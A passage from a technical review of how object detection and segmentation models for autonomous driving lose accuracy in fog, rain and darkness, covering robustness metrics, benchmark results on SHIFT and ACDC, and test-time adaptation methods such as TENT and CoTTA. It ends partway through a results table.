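
Their benchmark has 15 types of distortion, each at five severities. A single gradual shift counts as one type, so N_c is 1 and mPC is the mean height of the curve beyond the source domain. They rank models by mPC but also ask for A₀ and rPC, because a model can have a higher mPC by being more accurate overall or by losing less accuracy under distortion.

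The **worst-case score** is the lowest accuracy under any of the conditions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) uses the lowest mIoU over 15 distortions, all at the middle severity. This score is useful when a single failure matters more than the average, but it is the score most affected by noise, because the lowest of 15 uncertain values is likely to be too low by chance.

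The **area under the curve** accounts for the spacing of the severities. To compute it, one multiplies the average accuracy of each pair of neighbouring severities by the distance between them, adds up the results and divides by the full range. For Panwar and colleagues' detector, the area is 0.473 when accuracy is plotted against β. The plain mean of the four scores is higher, at 0.496, because it gives too much weight to the closely spaced mild levels.

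### Worked example: more accurate but less robust

The following numbers are invented. Two detectors face fog at five severities, starting with clear air:

| Severity | Model A (mAP) | Model B (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 |
| 25% | 56 | 39 |
| 50% | 50 | 37 |
| 75% | 42 | 34 |
| 100% | 36 | 30 |

Model A is more accurate at every severity. It also loses more, by every measure of loss:

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
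|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 100% | 36 | 30 | A |
| mPC (25% to 100%) | 46 | 35 | A |
| Worst-case score | 36 | 30 | A |
| Area under the curve | 49 | 36.25 | A |
| Relative drop at 100% | 40% | 25% | B |
| rPC | 76.7% | 87.5% | B |

Model A ranks first in accuracy and Model B ranks first in robustness. Model A is the better detector for a car that must drive in fog, because it detects more objects at every fog density. The robustness ranking is useful for other purposes, such as finding out which design or training method makes a model less sensitive to fog.

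Robustness scores can be misleading on their own. A detector with an mAP of 5 in all conditions would have a perfect rPC of 100%. Training that improves only clear-weather accuracy lowers rPC, even though the detector performs as well in fog as before.

### Five real detectors

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, found the same split between accuracy and robustness on real images. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them unchanged on 3,563 other clear images and on ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night images. Three of the detectors are YOLO models, which find objects in a single pass. The other two are Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which is based on a transformer.

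They use two scores. Drop (%) is the relative drop with improvements set to zero:

Drop (%) = max(0, (mAP_clear − mAP_weather) / mAP_clear × 100)

The Weather Robustness Index (WRI) has the same form as rPC, with four kinds of weather in place of the distortions:

WRI = average mAP over fog, rain, snow and night / mAP_clear

| Detector | Clear mAP | Average ACDC mAP | WRI | Drop at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
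| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.509 | 0.747 | 53.6% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.501 | 0.748 | 52.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.450 | 0.804 | 50.4% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.437 | 0.726 | 57.5% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.192 | 0.686 | 62.9% |

Faster R-CNN has the highest WRI, although YOLO11m is more accurate in clear weather and in each of the four other conditions. Fog caused almost no drop for any detector, and Faster R-CNN's mAP was 7% higher on ACDC's foggy images than on clear BDD100K images. Drop (%) records this gain as zero, but WRI includes it in full, which contributes to Faster R-CNN's lead.

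A performance gain in fog is unlikely to be caused by the fog. The test images come from a different country and camera than the training images, although Mahin and colleagues write that their design isolates the effect of the weather. The Swiss test scenes may contain cars that are easier to detect. Clear images from the same Swiss routes would have been a better baseline.

The averages also depend partly on very few objects. At night, cars lost 22–34% of their AP and buses 77–88%, but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars. Each class counts equally in mAP, so half of every night score depends on those 79 vehicles. Mahin and colleagues also report only one training run per detector, so the WRI gap of 0.0006 between YOLOv8m and YOLO11m is too small to rank them. DETR scored only 0.28 even in clear weather after training with the same learning rate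 as the others, so its low WRI may be due more to unsuitable training than to its transformer architecture.

### Does confidence still match accuracy?

A planning system that receives a box with confidence 0.9 should be able to expect that about nine in ten such boxes are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this. One sorts the N boxes into M bins by confidence and, in each bin B_m, compares the share of correct boxes with the average confidence:

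ECE = Σₘ (|B_m| / N) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

|B_m| is the number of boxes in the bin. Suppose a detector outputs 60 boxes with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are correct, and 40 boxes with an average confidence of 0.3, of which 12 are correct. The first bin is off by 0.15 and the second by nothing, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Mahin and colleagues count a box as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the labelled box exceeds 0.5. The YOLO detectors' calibration error stayed below 0.03 in all conditions. Faster R-CNN's rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. Faster R-CNN leads the robustness ranking, but its confidence scores are far less reliable than YOLO's.

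A detector can miss many objects and still have a low ECE, because ECE covers only the boxes that the detector outputs. YOLOv8n lost more than half its mAP at night, yet its ECE fell slightly, from 0.016 to 0.014. Large numbers of boxes with near-zero confidence can also lower the average when nearly all of them are wrong, because their confidence is then close to their accuracy.

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated over all of them. For one segmentation method on SHIFT, Sun and colleagues measured an ECE of 3.3% in clear daytime and 64.7% at night. Combining the outputs of several separately trained networks reduced the night value to 36.9%.

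### Detections lost below the cut-off

Because mAP uses confidence scores only to rank the predicted boxes, it can stay the same even when darkness lowers the scores of correct boxes below a deployed system's fixed cut-off.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how much this matters for YOLOv8x, a large detector whose parameters they left unchanged. They wanted it to miss at most 20% of objects on average. From n labelled images of one condition, they choose the highest cut-off that satisfies

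n / (n + 1) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ 0.2

where R is the average share of objects missed per image. The extra term is a safety margin for small samples. With 100 images, R may be at most 19.2%. The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same mix of conditions as the labelled ones.

On BDD100K, a cut-off chosen on clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night. Separate cut-offs for night images brought misses back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. In DAWN, a collection of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, separate cut-offs also met the limit, with only 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. A single cut-off for all of DAWN missed 25% of objects in fog.

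If the detector outputs no matching box for an object, no confidence cut-off can recover that object. Taylor and colleagues found no matching box for 11–18% of objects, even when they kept boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001.

They also propose letting the user set λ, the number of false boxes worth accepting to avoid one miss. The system then keeps a box if its estimated probability of being a real object is at least 1 / (1 + λ), or 10% for a λ of 9. They have planned but not yet run parts of the evaluation, including the test of a guaranteed miss rate with this rule. Early results suggest that separate cut-offs for each kind of weather bring almost no benefit once λ is fixed.

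A degradation curve for a real vehicle should therefore come with curves for the share of objects missed and the number of false boxes per image, both measured at the cut-off the vehicle uses.

### Comparing two rankings

To check whether a simulator ranks models as real images do, researchers need a measure of agreement. Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves. If model i scores xᵢ in one test and yᵢ in the other, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

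r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The Pearson correlation coefficient is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relationship. Agnihotri and colleagues use it to compare scores on distorted and real images.

Kendall's rank correlation uses only the order. For each pair of models, one checks whether both tests put the same model ahead. With C pairs in agreement, D in disagreement and n models, and no ties,

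τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Average ACDC mAP and WRI rank the five detectors in Mahin and colleagues' study in the same order for seven of the ten possible pairs and in the opposite order for three, so Kendall's τ is 0.4. The Pearson correlation between the two scores is 0.69, which looks like fairly strong agreement, but nearly all of that agreement comes from DETR, which is far behind on both scores. Without DETR, the Pearson correlation falls to −0.16 and Kendall's τ to 0.

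Kendall's measure also has a weakness: it counts a swap between YOLOv8m and YOLO11m as a full disagreement, even though the gap between them is meaningless. Resampling the test sequences and recomputing τ each time shows how much τ depends on such near-ties. Complete agreement is also weaker evidence when there are few models, since two random orderings agree completely one time in six for three models but only one time in 120 for five.

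A large, well-trained model tends to be more accurate than a small one in both simulated and real fog, so the accuracy rankings can agree even if simulated fog affects models quite differently from real fog. Testing whether a simulator reproduces the effect of the weather therefore also requires comparing relative drops in accuracy.

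## How much accuracy do detection and segmentation models lose?

In the main experiment on SHIFT, Sun and colleagues trained one model per task on clear-daytime images and tested each model without retraining in six other conditions. They trained a Faster R-CNN detector on 50,000 images and DRN-D, a convolutional network for semantic segmentation, on 20,000. They varied the weather only in daytime and the time of day only under clear skies.

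| Condition | Faster R-CNN (mAP) | Relative drop | DRN-D (mIoU) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daytime (source) | 46.9 | none | 83.6 | none |
| Partly cloudy | 47.4 | 1% gain | 79.3 | 5% |
| Overcast | 41.1 | 12% | 79.4 | 5% |
| Rain | 41.3 | 12% | 54.6 | 35% |
| Fog | 21.0 | 55% | 62.4 | 25% |
| Dawn or dusk | 37.3 | 20% | 60.8 | 27% |
| Night | 15.4 | 67% | 42.8 | 49% |

Faster R-CNN dates from 2015 and DRN-D from 2017, so these scores don't measure how much accuracy a current model would lose.

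Detection loses more accuracy than segmentation at night, but this doesn't show that detection is the more fragile task. When a distant car vanishes in the dark, the detector misses a whole object, while the segmentation model gets only a few pixels wrong. The order of the conditions within each column is more informative. Accuracy is lowest at night for both tasks, but fog and rain rank differently between them.

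### Fog hurts detection more, rain hurts segmentation more

Faster R-CNN loses more than four times as much accuracy in fog as in rain. Most of its errors are missed objects. Its AP for cars falls by 74% in fog and by 40% in rain. Fog can easily hide many of the objects in SHIFT. About 41% of the dataset's boxes are smaller than 15 pixels (the square root of their area), and many of these must belong to distant road users, which lose the most contrast.

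The 40% loss for cars in rain is puzzling next to a 12% loss in mAP. If both numbers come from the same detector, the other five classes must lose less than 12% on average. The number for cars may instead come from another detector in the study.

Rain also lowers detection accuracy no more than overcast skies do. Faster R-CNN scores 41.3 in rain and 41.1 under overcast skies without rain. Rain in SHIFT always comes with heavy cloud, so the duller light could account for the whole loss, and falling drops and puddles may add little.

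Cloud cover doesn't explain the drop in segmentation accuracy in rain. DRN-D scores 79.4 under overcast skies but 54.6 in rain, about 25 points lower. IoU falls most for sky, by 69%, because the network labels so much of it as building. It rarely makes this mistake in fog.

The sky class alone can't account for a loss of 29 points, though, because mIoU weights every class equally. *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025) scores SHIFT over 14 classes, so even a fall of 69 points in one class would lower mIoU by only 69 / 14 = 4.9 points. Most of the loss in rain must therefore come from other classes. Building is probably one of them, since every sky pixel labelled as building lowers the IoU of both classes.

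The sky errors do more to explain why rain is worse than fog. The two conditions are only 7.8 points apart, and these errors could account for more than half of that gap.

The tasks may disagree because semantic segmentation works pixel by pixel, or because it includes background classes such as sky and road. Instance segmentation helps to separate these explanations, since it outlines each car or pedestrian pixel by pixel but ignores the background. Mask R-CNN, the instance segmentation model that Sun and colleagues used, lost 52% of its mAP in fog and 11% in rain, almost the same as the detector. Working with pixels therefore doesn't in itself make a model vulnerable to rain. The background classes are a likelier cause, although Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN and may share its weaknesses.

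### Each condition is a mixture

The scores in the table come from SHIFT's discrete set, where each label mixes several severities. "Fog" covers densities of 30 and 90, and "rain" covers precipitation values of 20, 50 and 100.

The same score can therefore result from very different degradation curves. Faster R-CNN's 21.0 in fog could mean that it scores about 21 in both light and heavy fog, or about 40 in light fog and almost nothing in heavy fog. Fog hurts detection more than rain in this mixture, but a dataset with mostly light fog might reverse that result.

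SHIFT's three times of day give a rough curve of accuracy against the sun's altitude. According to SHIFT's published recipe, the sun's average altitude is 35 degrees in daytime, 1.5 degrees at dawn or dusk and −3.5 degrees at night.

| Stretch | Change in average sun altitude | mAP lost per degree | mIoU lost per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime to dawn or dusk | 33.5° | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Dawn or dusk to night | 5° | 4.4 | 3.6 |

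Both models lose accuracy much faster once the sun is near or below the horizon. The segmentation model, DRN-D, loses more of its accuracy early. By dusk, it has lost 56% of what it will lose at night, compared with 30% for the detection model, Faster R-CNN. Three averages can't show at which point in the sun's last few degrees of descent the models lose accuracy fastest.

The size of the loss also depends on the simulator, and night can be a far easier test in one than in another. When Sun and colleagues trained DRN-D on daytime images from the video-game dataset VIPER, it scored 59.3 by day, 55.1 at night and 53.0 in rain. Its largest relative drop, in rain, was 10.6%, compared with 48.8% on SHIFT. The game's designers may have kept the streets bright at night so that it stayed playable.

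### Mild shifts that raise the score

Some models did slightly better away from the source domain. Faster R-CNN gained half a point under partly cloudy skies, and Mask R-CNN gained a tenth of a point. These gains are small enough to be noise, especially since the cloudy sequences show different streets and traffic.

Models for two other tasks improved more under cloudy skies. The average error of RAFT, a network that estimates how far each pixel moves between frames, fell from 2.26 pixels in clear daytime to 2.01 under partly cloudy skies. A depth estimation network's error fell from 9.6 in clear daytime to 8.9 under overcast skies. Weaker shadows might make both tasks easier.

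In Sun and colleagues' main results, the instance segmentation score falls from 39.3 to 34.0 in overcast weather, even though they cite this case as their example of a gain. A smaller model in a separate experiment of theirs did improve, scoring 63.9 for vehicles in clear daytime and 65.7 under overcast skies. The effect of a mild shift can apparently depend on how the model was trained and which classes are counted.

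### Training on several tasks at once

That smaller model comes from a test of whether learning a second task makes a network more robust. Sun and colleagues used DRN-D as a shared feature extractor, with a separate output stage for each task. They trained networks on all 15 combinations of semantic segmentation, instance segmentation, depth estimation and optical flow (the pixel-motion task that RAFT performs), using the same 5,000 clear-daytime frames each time.

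| Tasks learned with semantic segmentation | mIoU in clear daytime | Average mIoU in six other conditions | mIoU at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 24.9 | 8.9 |
| Optical flow | 69.4 | 31.3 | 9.8 |
| Depth | 75.2 | 31.9 | 9.9 |
| Instance segmentation | 74.8 | 45.1 | 23.6 |
| Depth and instance segmentation | 75.0 | 42.7 | 20.5 |
| All three | 74.7 | 40.4 | 19.3 |

Adding instance segmentation raised the average score outside the source domain by 81% and cut the relative drop from 64% to 40%. Depth estimation raised the clear-weather score just as much but produced only a third of the gain outside the source domain, so better clear-weather accuracy can't explain the improvement from instance segmentation.

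Sun and colleagues suggest that a network that must both find and outline objects learns more general features. Adding semantic segmentation to instance segmentation helped much less than the reverse, raising the average outside the source domain only from 34.2 to 37.9. Some combinations made results worse. Outside the source domain, the average optical flow error was 8.6 pixels when the network learned only that task and 10.4 when it also learned semantic segmentation.

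The experiment used few images, and Sun and colleagues halved the width and height of each to 640 by 400 pixels to fit the combined networks into memory. Robustness was much lower as a result. The best combination averaged 45.1 mIoU over the six conditions, compared with 63.2 for DRN-D in the main experiment, where it had four times as many training images and no help from other tasks.

Clouds alone cut the small single-task model's score from 69.1 to 40.6, while the model in the main experiment lost only about 4 points. The second task may have helped so much because the network had too little training data. Repeating the experiment with full-size images and the larger training set would show whether the benefit remains.

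### A newer detector in fog

Newer models can also lose a lot of accuracy. Panwar and colleagues found that YOLOv8-m, a detector from 2023, lost 61% of its mAP in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. This figure isn't comparable with Faster R-CNN's 55% loss on SHIFT, because the fog, the object classes and the training data all differ.

Panwar and colleagues also tested two remedies, and the results help to separate errors caused by the detector's unfamiliarity with fog from errors caused by lost image detail. They trained a new detector at each fog density, and they also tried keeping the clear-weather detector and removing some of the fog from the image first. The dehazing results in the table are for the dark channel prior, a formula from 2009 that needs no training.

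| Visibility | Clear-weather detector | Same detector after dehazing | Detector trained in this fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.557 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.647 |

In clear air, the original detector scored 0.692. The detectors trained in fog match or beat that score at visibilities of 165 and 100 metres, so almost all of the original detector's loss at those visibilities comes from a lack of suitable training. The labels extend only to 100 metres, so every labelled vehicle is within visible range in both cases. At 50 metres, some labelled vehicles are beyond visible range, and even the detector trained in fog scores below 0.692.

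Panwar and colleagues suggest that moderate fog may even help a detector trained on foggy images, by making distracting backgrounds fainter. Dehazing recovered only 40–50% of the lost accuracy.

They then tried a neural network they had trained on matching pairs of clear and foggy images. Its output was far closer to the true clear image than the 2009 formula's, but the detector did no better with it. An image that looks restored to a person, or scores well on a standard measure of image quality, isn't necessarily easier for a detector.

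Detectors that use lidar lost less accuracy. One trained on light fog scored 0.913 in light fog and 0.755 in dense fog, a drop of 17%, while the clear-weather camera detector fell by 52% between the same two densities. The gap is partly because the lidar detector was trained on fog and only had to find vehicles within 40 metres. Panwar and colleagues also chose the best saved version of the lidar detector separately for each test density, so its two scores may come from different versions.

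Thicker fog also generally makes pedestrians harder to detect. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes CARLA tests in which each run used one type of pedestrian and one weather severity. Children were harder to detect than adults throughout, while skin tone and gender made little difference. The gaps between groups shrank in heavier fog, presumably because the detector then missed adults as well.

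### Seeing a stop sign in time

Average accuracy over many objects can hide a failure to detect a critical one. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a February 2026 study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests detection of a single stop sign in CARLA. A car approaches the sign at 30 miles per hour and needs 25.55 metres to stop on a dry road. The study uses five detectors, including YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and a faster successor to DETR, without additional training.

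The study measures detectors' confidence instead of mAP. Any detector's confidence below 0.20 counts as zero, and the average over all five detectors must reach 0.75 before the car gets within stopping distance. The first 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4) combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun altitude and the sun's compass direction with four degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 scenarios covered more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction.

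Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect of all the weather settings. YOLOv8's confidence fell as fog density rose from 0 to 67%, whether or not something blocked the sign. Its results were least stable at night in the densest fog.

Four of the cases that the study describes in detail have the same obstruction, a parked ambulance that hides part of the sign:

| Weather and light | Distance at which average confidence reaches 0.75 |
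|---|---|
| Dry and clear, daytime | 13.6 m |
| Heavy rain, night | 12.6 m |
| Heavy rain and some cloud, daytime | 11–12 m |
| Rain, fog and cloud, night | 11–12 m |

In all four cases, the detectors recognise the sign too late. The ambulance causes most of the delay, and bad weather adds at most about 2.5 metres. These cases were chosen to illustrate failures, so they don't show the average effect of weather.

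The test is also too lenient in rain because it uses the stopping distance for a dry road. The study's formula gives 50.7 metres on wet asphalt, so a car in heavy rain would have to recognise the sign from twice as far away as the test requires. Heavy rain is also the condition in which recognition comes latest.

Disagreement between the detectors, which the study uses as a warning, can also mislead, because all five agree perfectly when they all miss the sign. In a test with a real car at 25 miles per hour, a person partly blocked the sign, and average confidence stayed at zero until the car was closer to the sign than its stopping distance. The detectors disagreed very little during that time.

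### When several conditions change together

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, changed up to three conditions at once. Their scores measure closed-loop driving, not detection or segmentation. A network steers a simulated car, and each decision affects what the camera sees next. A run lasts up to 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, and succeeds if the car reaches the end without leaving the road or failing in another way.

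| Change from the training conditions | Average drop in driving success |
|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Cars to animals on the road | 10% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Countryside to city | 31% |
| Countryside to city and day to night | 29% |
| Spring to summer and day to night | 81% |

Changing the scene to both night and city removed 29% of successes on average, less than the 52% or so expected if each change independently removed 31%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lights at night may restore some useful edges.

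Their results for one network cast doubt on how much of these drops the named conditions caused. It succeeded in 61% of city runs by day, 85% of city runs at night and 92% of runs on country roads at night. For lighting alone to explain the difference between the city results, darkness would have to make driving there much easier. The simulator, VISTA, builds its scenes from recordings of real drives, so runs under different conditions may also use different roads. The night recording may have gentler bends or less traffic.

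The largest single drop, 85% from autumn to spring, is similarly suspect because the autumn-trained network that Mallak and Maalouf describe learned from only one recorded drive. Rain's small effect is easier to believe, but it is weak evidence about perception scores, because a car can still follow the road when its network loses mIoU by mistaking sky for a building.

Large pre-trained image models made the biggest difference. A small vision transformer that learned to steer directly from pixels succeeded in every run in its training conditions, but in only 63%, 56% and 49% of runs after one, two and three changes. When the same kind of network received features from BLIP-2, a large model trained on images and text, its success rate stayed between 87% and 90%. However, BLIP-2 took about 2.4 seconds per decision, which is too slow for driving. Features from CLIP, a faster model, gave success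 rates of 85–89% and took about four times as long as the small transformer, which needed 17 milliseconds per decision. Detection and segmentation models built on such features might also degrade less, but these driving tests don't measure that.

### Few curves for frozen models

SHIFT's continuous sequences are well suited to measuring a frozen model's accuracy as conditions change in small steps, but hardly anyone seems to have published such a curve. Few frozen-model results on the dataset cover recent detectors or segmentation models. For newer detectors, the closest test is the one Panwar and colleagues ran at three fog densities, but each density is fixed for a whole scene.

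Papers that use the continuous sequences mostly study test-time adaptation, with an unadapted model as the baseline. The models are often old or only partly updated. *Continual Adaptation* (2025), for instance, uses Faster R-CNN on SHIFT, with a newer transformer to extract image features. In *What, How, and When Should Object Detectors Update*, the unadapted detector performs particularly poorly in fog and at dawn, but the scores are grouped by condition, so they don't show how accuracy changes as conditions gradually change.

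Some baselines may not measure degradation from clear daytime. *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* trains its starting model on SHIFT's discrete sequences. Unless the training data leaves out the rainy, foggy and night sequences, the model has already been trained on the conditions used in the test.

Sun and colleagues plot segmentation accuracy along the continuous sequences for a model that updates itself on every frame. They show the frozen model's accuracy only as two horizontal lines, one for the source domain and one for the target domain.

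## What happens when a model adapts during the shift?

A frozen model has no memory of earlier frames, so its output for a foggy frame is the same whether the minute before was clear or foggy. Researchers can therefore measure its degradation on SHIFT's fixed-condition sequences, which far outnumber the continuous ones. Under test-time adaptation, every frame changes the model's parameters slightly, so testing the model requires recordings in which one condition turns into another. Most researchers who use the continuous sequences use them for this purpose.

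If θₜ stands for the parameters at frame xₜ, the update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α × ∇L(xₜ; θₜ)

L is a loss computed without labels, ∇L is the direction in which it grows fastest, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Because θₜ depends on all earlier frames, accuracy no longer depends on severity alone. The model can score differently at the same fog density depending on whether the fog is thickening or clearing, and a slow nightfall can produce a different final model than a fast one.

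*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) names two risks: catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses what it learned in the source domain, and error accumulation, in which it trains on its own mistakes and so makes more.

### TENT: making the model more certain

TENT, a method from 2021, updates the model so that its predictions become more confident. For segmentation, it works like this:

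1. The model gives each pixel a probability for every class.
2. TENT computes the entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σ p × ln p, summed over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and high when several classes share it.
3. It averages the entropy over the image and finds the parameter changes that would lower it.
4. It takes one small step in that direction and moves on to the next frame.

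Suppose a model assigns a pixel at dusk probabilities of 0.50 for building, 0.40 for sky and 0.10 for tree, which gives an entropy of 0.94. Updates that shift the probabilities to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 lower the entropy to 0.38. This improves the prediction if the pixel shows a building, but makes the model more confident in a wrong answer if it shows sky. The loss is the same in both cases because it uses no labels.

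TENT limits the damage by changing only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network:

output = γ × (input − μ) / σ + β

A model can adapt during the shift by normalizing its features with the mean μ and standard deviation σ computed from the test images instead of the training images. It also learns the scale γ and offset β by lowering the entropy of its predictions.

The new μ and σ can matter more than the entropy step. *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* reports results for a DeepLabV3+ network on Cityscapes images with artificial brightness, fog, frost and snow, repeated ten times in a row. In the first round, TENT raised the average mIoU from 37.2 to 54.6. Replacing μ and σ alone raised it to 53.5, which is nearly all of the gain. By the tenth round, the entropy step had caused TENT to fall to 29.9, well below the unadapted network,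 while replacing μ and σ alone still gave 53.5.

Video also biases the statistics because, as Maharana and colleagues point out, the same kinds of object fill one driving frame after another. After several minutes on an empty motorway, μ and σ describe road and sky, but the next frame may show a crowded junction.

### CoTTA: learning from a slow-moving teacher

CoTTA, from 2022, uses two copies of the source model, called the teacher and the student. For each frame, it goes through these steps:

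1. The teacher predicts a class for every pixel. These predictions serve as pseudo-labels, a substitute for real labels.
2. If the source model's confidence is low, CoTTA also runs the teacher on altered versions of the frame, such as flipped or rescaled copies, and uses the average of the N predictions as the pseudo-label: (1 / N) × Σ f(altered version i; θ_teacher).
3. The student takes a training step towards the pseudo-labels.
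4. The teacher moves a little towards the student: θ_teacher ← 0.999 × θ_teacher + 0.001 × θ_student.
5. CoTTA resets some randomly chosen student parameters to their source values, to counter forgetting.

Averaging a model's predictions over several versions of a frame helps when the errors depend on an object's position or size in the image. If the model assigns a sky pixel probabilities of 0.44, 0.58 and 0.60 of being sky in three versions, the average is 0.54, and the pseudo-label is correct even if the first prediction was wrong.

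The teacher changes slowly. After k frames, the source parameters have a weight of 0.999ᵏ in it. At the midpoint of SHIFT's shortest sequences, after about 200 frames, that weight is 82%. At the midpoint of sequences ten times as long, it is 14%. If adaptation starts afresh with each sequence, the teacher that labels the darkest frames of a short sequence is still mostly the original model. This protects it from errors but limits how much it can adapt to night.

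CoTTA also requires a lot of computation and memory. On SegFormer-B5, a segmentation transformer, it trains about 85 million parameters, while TENT trains only 80,000. CoTTA also has to keep a second network in memory.

### One jump or several steps

Sun and colleagues tested whether a model adapts better when it meets the intermediate conditions on the way. They did this offline with ADVENT, a method that trains on labelled source images and unlabelled target images together. ADVENT also works on entropy, but it trains the segmentation network against a second network that learns to tell the two domains apart by their entropy patterns. In one version of the test, the model went straight from clear daytime to the target. In the other, it adapted to each intermediate condition in turn. The scores are mIoU for DRN-D:

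| Target | No adaptation | One jump | Through intermediate conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 42.8 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Rain | 54.6 | 61.0 | 64.9 |
| Fog | 62.4 | 59.1 | 57.3 |

Adapting in steps recovered 36% of the accuracy that the frozen model lost in rain, but only 11% of what it lost at night. In fog, adapting made the model worse, and adapting in steps did more harm than adapting in one jump.

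In all three cases, adapting through intermediate conditions had 1.5 to 1.8 times the effect of adapting in one jump, whether that effect was good or bad. This makes sense if each step builds on the result of the last. Gradual change would then help more when adapting to the unlabelled images improves the model, and do more harm when it makes the model worse. An engineer without labelled target images couldn't tell in advance which would happen. With only three conditions and one method, though, the pattern could be a coincidence.

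Sun and colleagues ran a second experiment on the continuous day-to-night sequences. They added TENT, which they extended to segmentation and ran separately on each sequence. For the offline strategies, they treated each of the 20 pooled bins as a separate domain. TENT did best when only a few sequences were available. With enough sequences, adapting from bin to bin outperformed every alternative, including training on all the changed bins at once.

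The result is partly due to how the strategies use data. TENT learns only from the sequence it is running on, so more sequences can't improve it. The offline strategies need a collection of recordings from the target conditions, which a car entering unfamiliar fog doesn't have. Most steps from one bin to the next also stay within daylight.

### The right learning rate depends on the speed

Sun and colleagues ran TENT on day-to-night sequences of all three lengths with several learning rates. TENT needed higher learning rates when the change was faster.

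If every update pushes the parameters the same way, the total change after n frames is proportional to α × n, where α is the learning rate. The outward leg has about 200 frames in the shortest sequences, 2,000 in the middle ones and 20,000 in the longest. To reach nightfall with the same parameters in all three, the model would need a tenth of the shortest sequences' learning rate in the middle ones and a hundredth in the longest. Real updates don't all point the same way, so these factors are only a guide.

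The right learning rate is hard to choose in practice, because a car can't predict whether the fog ahead will thicken over two minutes or two hours, and it has no labels for tuning the rate. A rate tuned on SHIFT's shortest sequences, where the sun sinks more than a thousand times faster than in reality, would probably be far too high for a real evening. This also complicates comparisons between adaptation methods, since one method may beat another at a given speed of change only because its learning rate happens to suit that speed.

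### Back to daylight

Each continuous sequence returns to its starting conditions, so researchers can measure forgetting. At various points along a sequence, Sun and colleagues tested the current version of the model on the source domain, the target domain and the conditions at that point.

By the midpoint, TENT had improved accuracy in the target domain and reduced it in the source domain. On the shortest sequences, the learning rate that worked best in the target domain caused the largest loss in the source domain. Source accuracy did not recover when the original conditions returned. A car that adapted overnight would start the morning with a worse daytime model than it was delivered with. Sun and colleagues conclude that the adapted model can't be used safely in the source domain.

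TENT doesn't adapt back to daylight, probably because its loss, the entropy of the model's predictions, measures certainty rather than accuracy. If the adapted model is confident in its daytime errors, the entropy is already low, so there is little to push the parameters back.

One remedy is to store the original parameters and reload them when the original conditions return. That would be easy for daylight, since a car can compute the sun's altitude. For fog or rain, the car would need a reliable way to recognise that the weather has cleared. CoTTA's random resets work without detecting such changes, but they also erase some of what the model has learned about the current conditions.

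### Newer methods on SHIFT

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal Projection Subspace to Aggregate Online Prior-knowledge for Continual Test-time Adaptation*, keep the source model frozen and train a small correction beside it. A layer with weights W₀ then uses

W = W₀ + BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices that together have far fewer entries than W₀. Removing BA restores the original model exactly, so forgetting is reversible. An extra loss term pushes the columns of the correction towards right angles to each other, which Li and colleagues argue preserves existing knowledge. They call the method OoPk. It also has a teacher and a student, but the student sees the frame with about three quarters of its area blanked out and must work out the rest from context.

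CoTICA, the method proposed in *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts*, changes how the teacher's labels come about. CoTTA uses one fixed confidence threshold to decide when to average over altered images. CoTICA sets a threshold for each class in each image:

threshold = 0.9 × τ₀ + 0.1 × φ

τ₀ is a fixed starting value, 0.8 in the SHIFT tests, and φ is a confidence level taken from the class's own pixels in that image. A class with a φ of 0.6 gets a threshold of 0.78, so the adjustment is small. CoTICA also gives uncertain classes more weight in training. A class with an average confidence of 0.5 counts 125 times as much as one with 0.9, because the weight is the cube of one minus the confidence.

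Both methods have results on SHIFT's continuous sequences, next to TENT, CoTTA and the unadapted model. These are the mIoU scores from Li and colleagues:

| Method | Day to night | Clear to fog | Clear to rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 73.54 | 50.83 | 79.12 |
| TENT | 74.42 | 50.90 | 80.12 |
| CoTTA | 74.19 | 52.08 | 79.85 |
| OoPk (larger version) | 75.04 | 52.31 | 80.61 |

The scores for CoTICA come from a separate experiment:

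| Method | Day to night | Clear to fog | Clear to rain |
|---|---|---|---|
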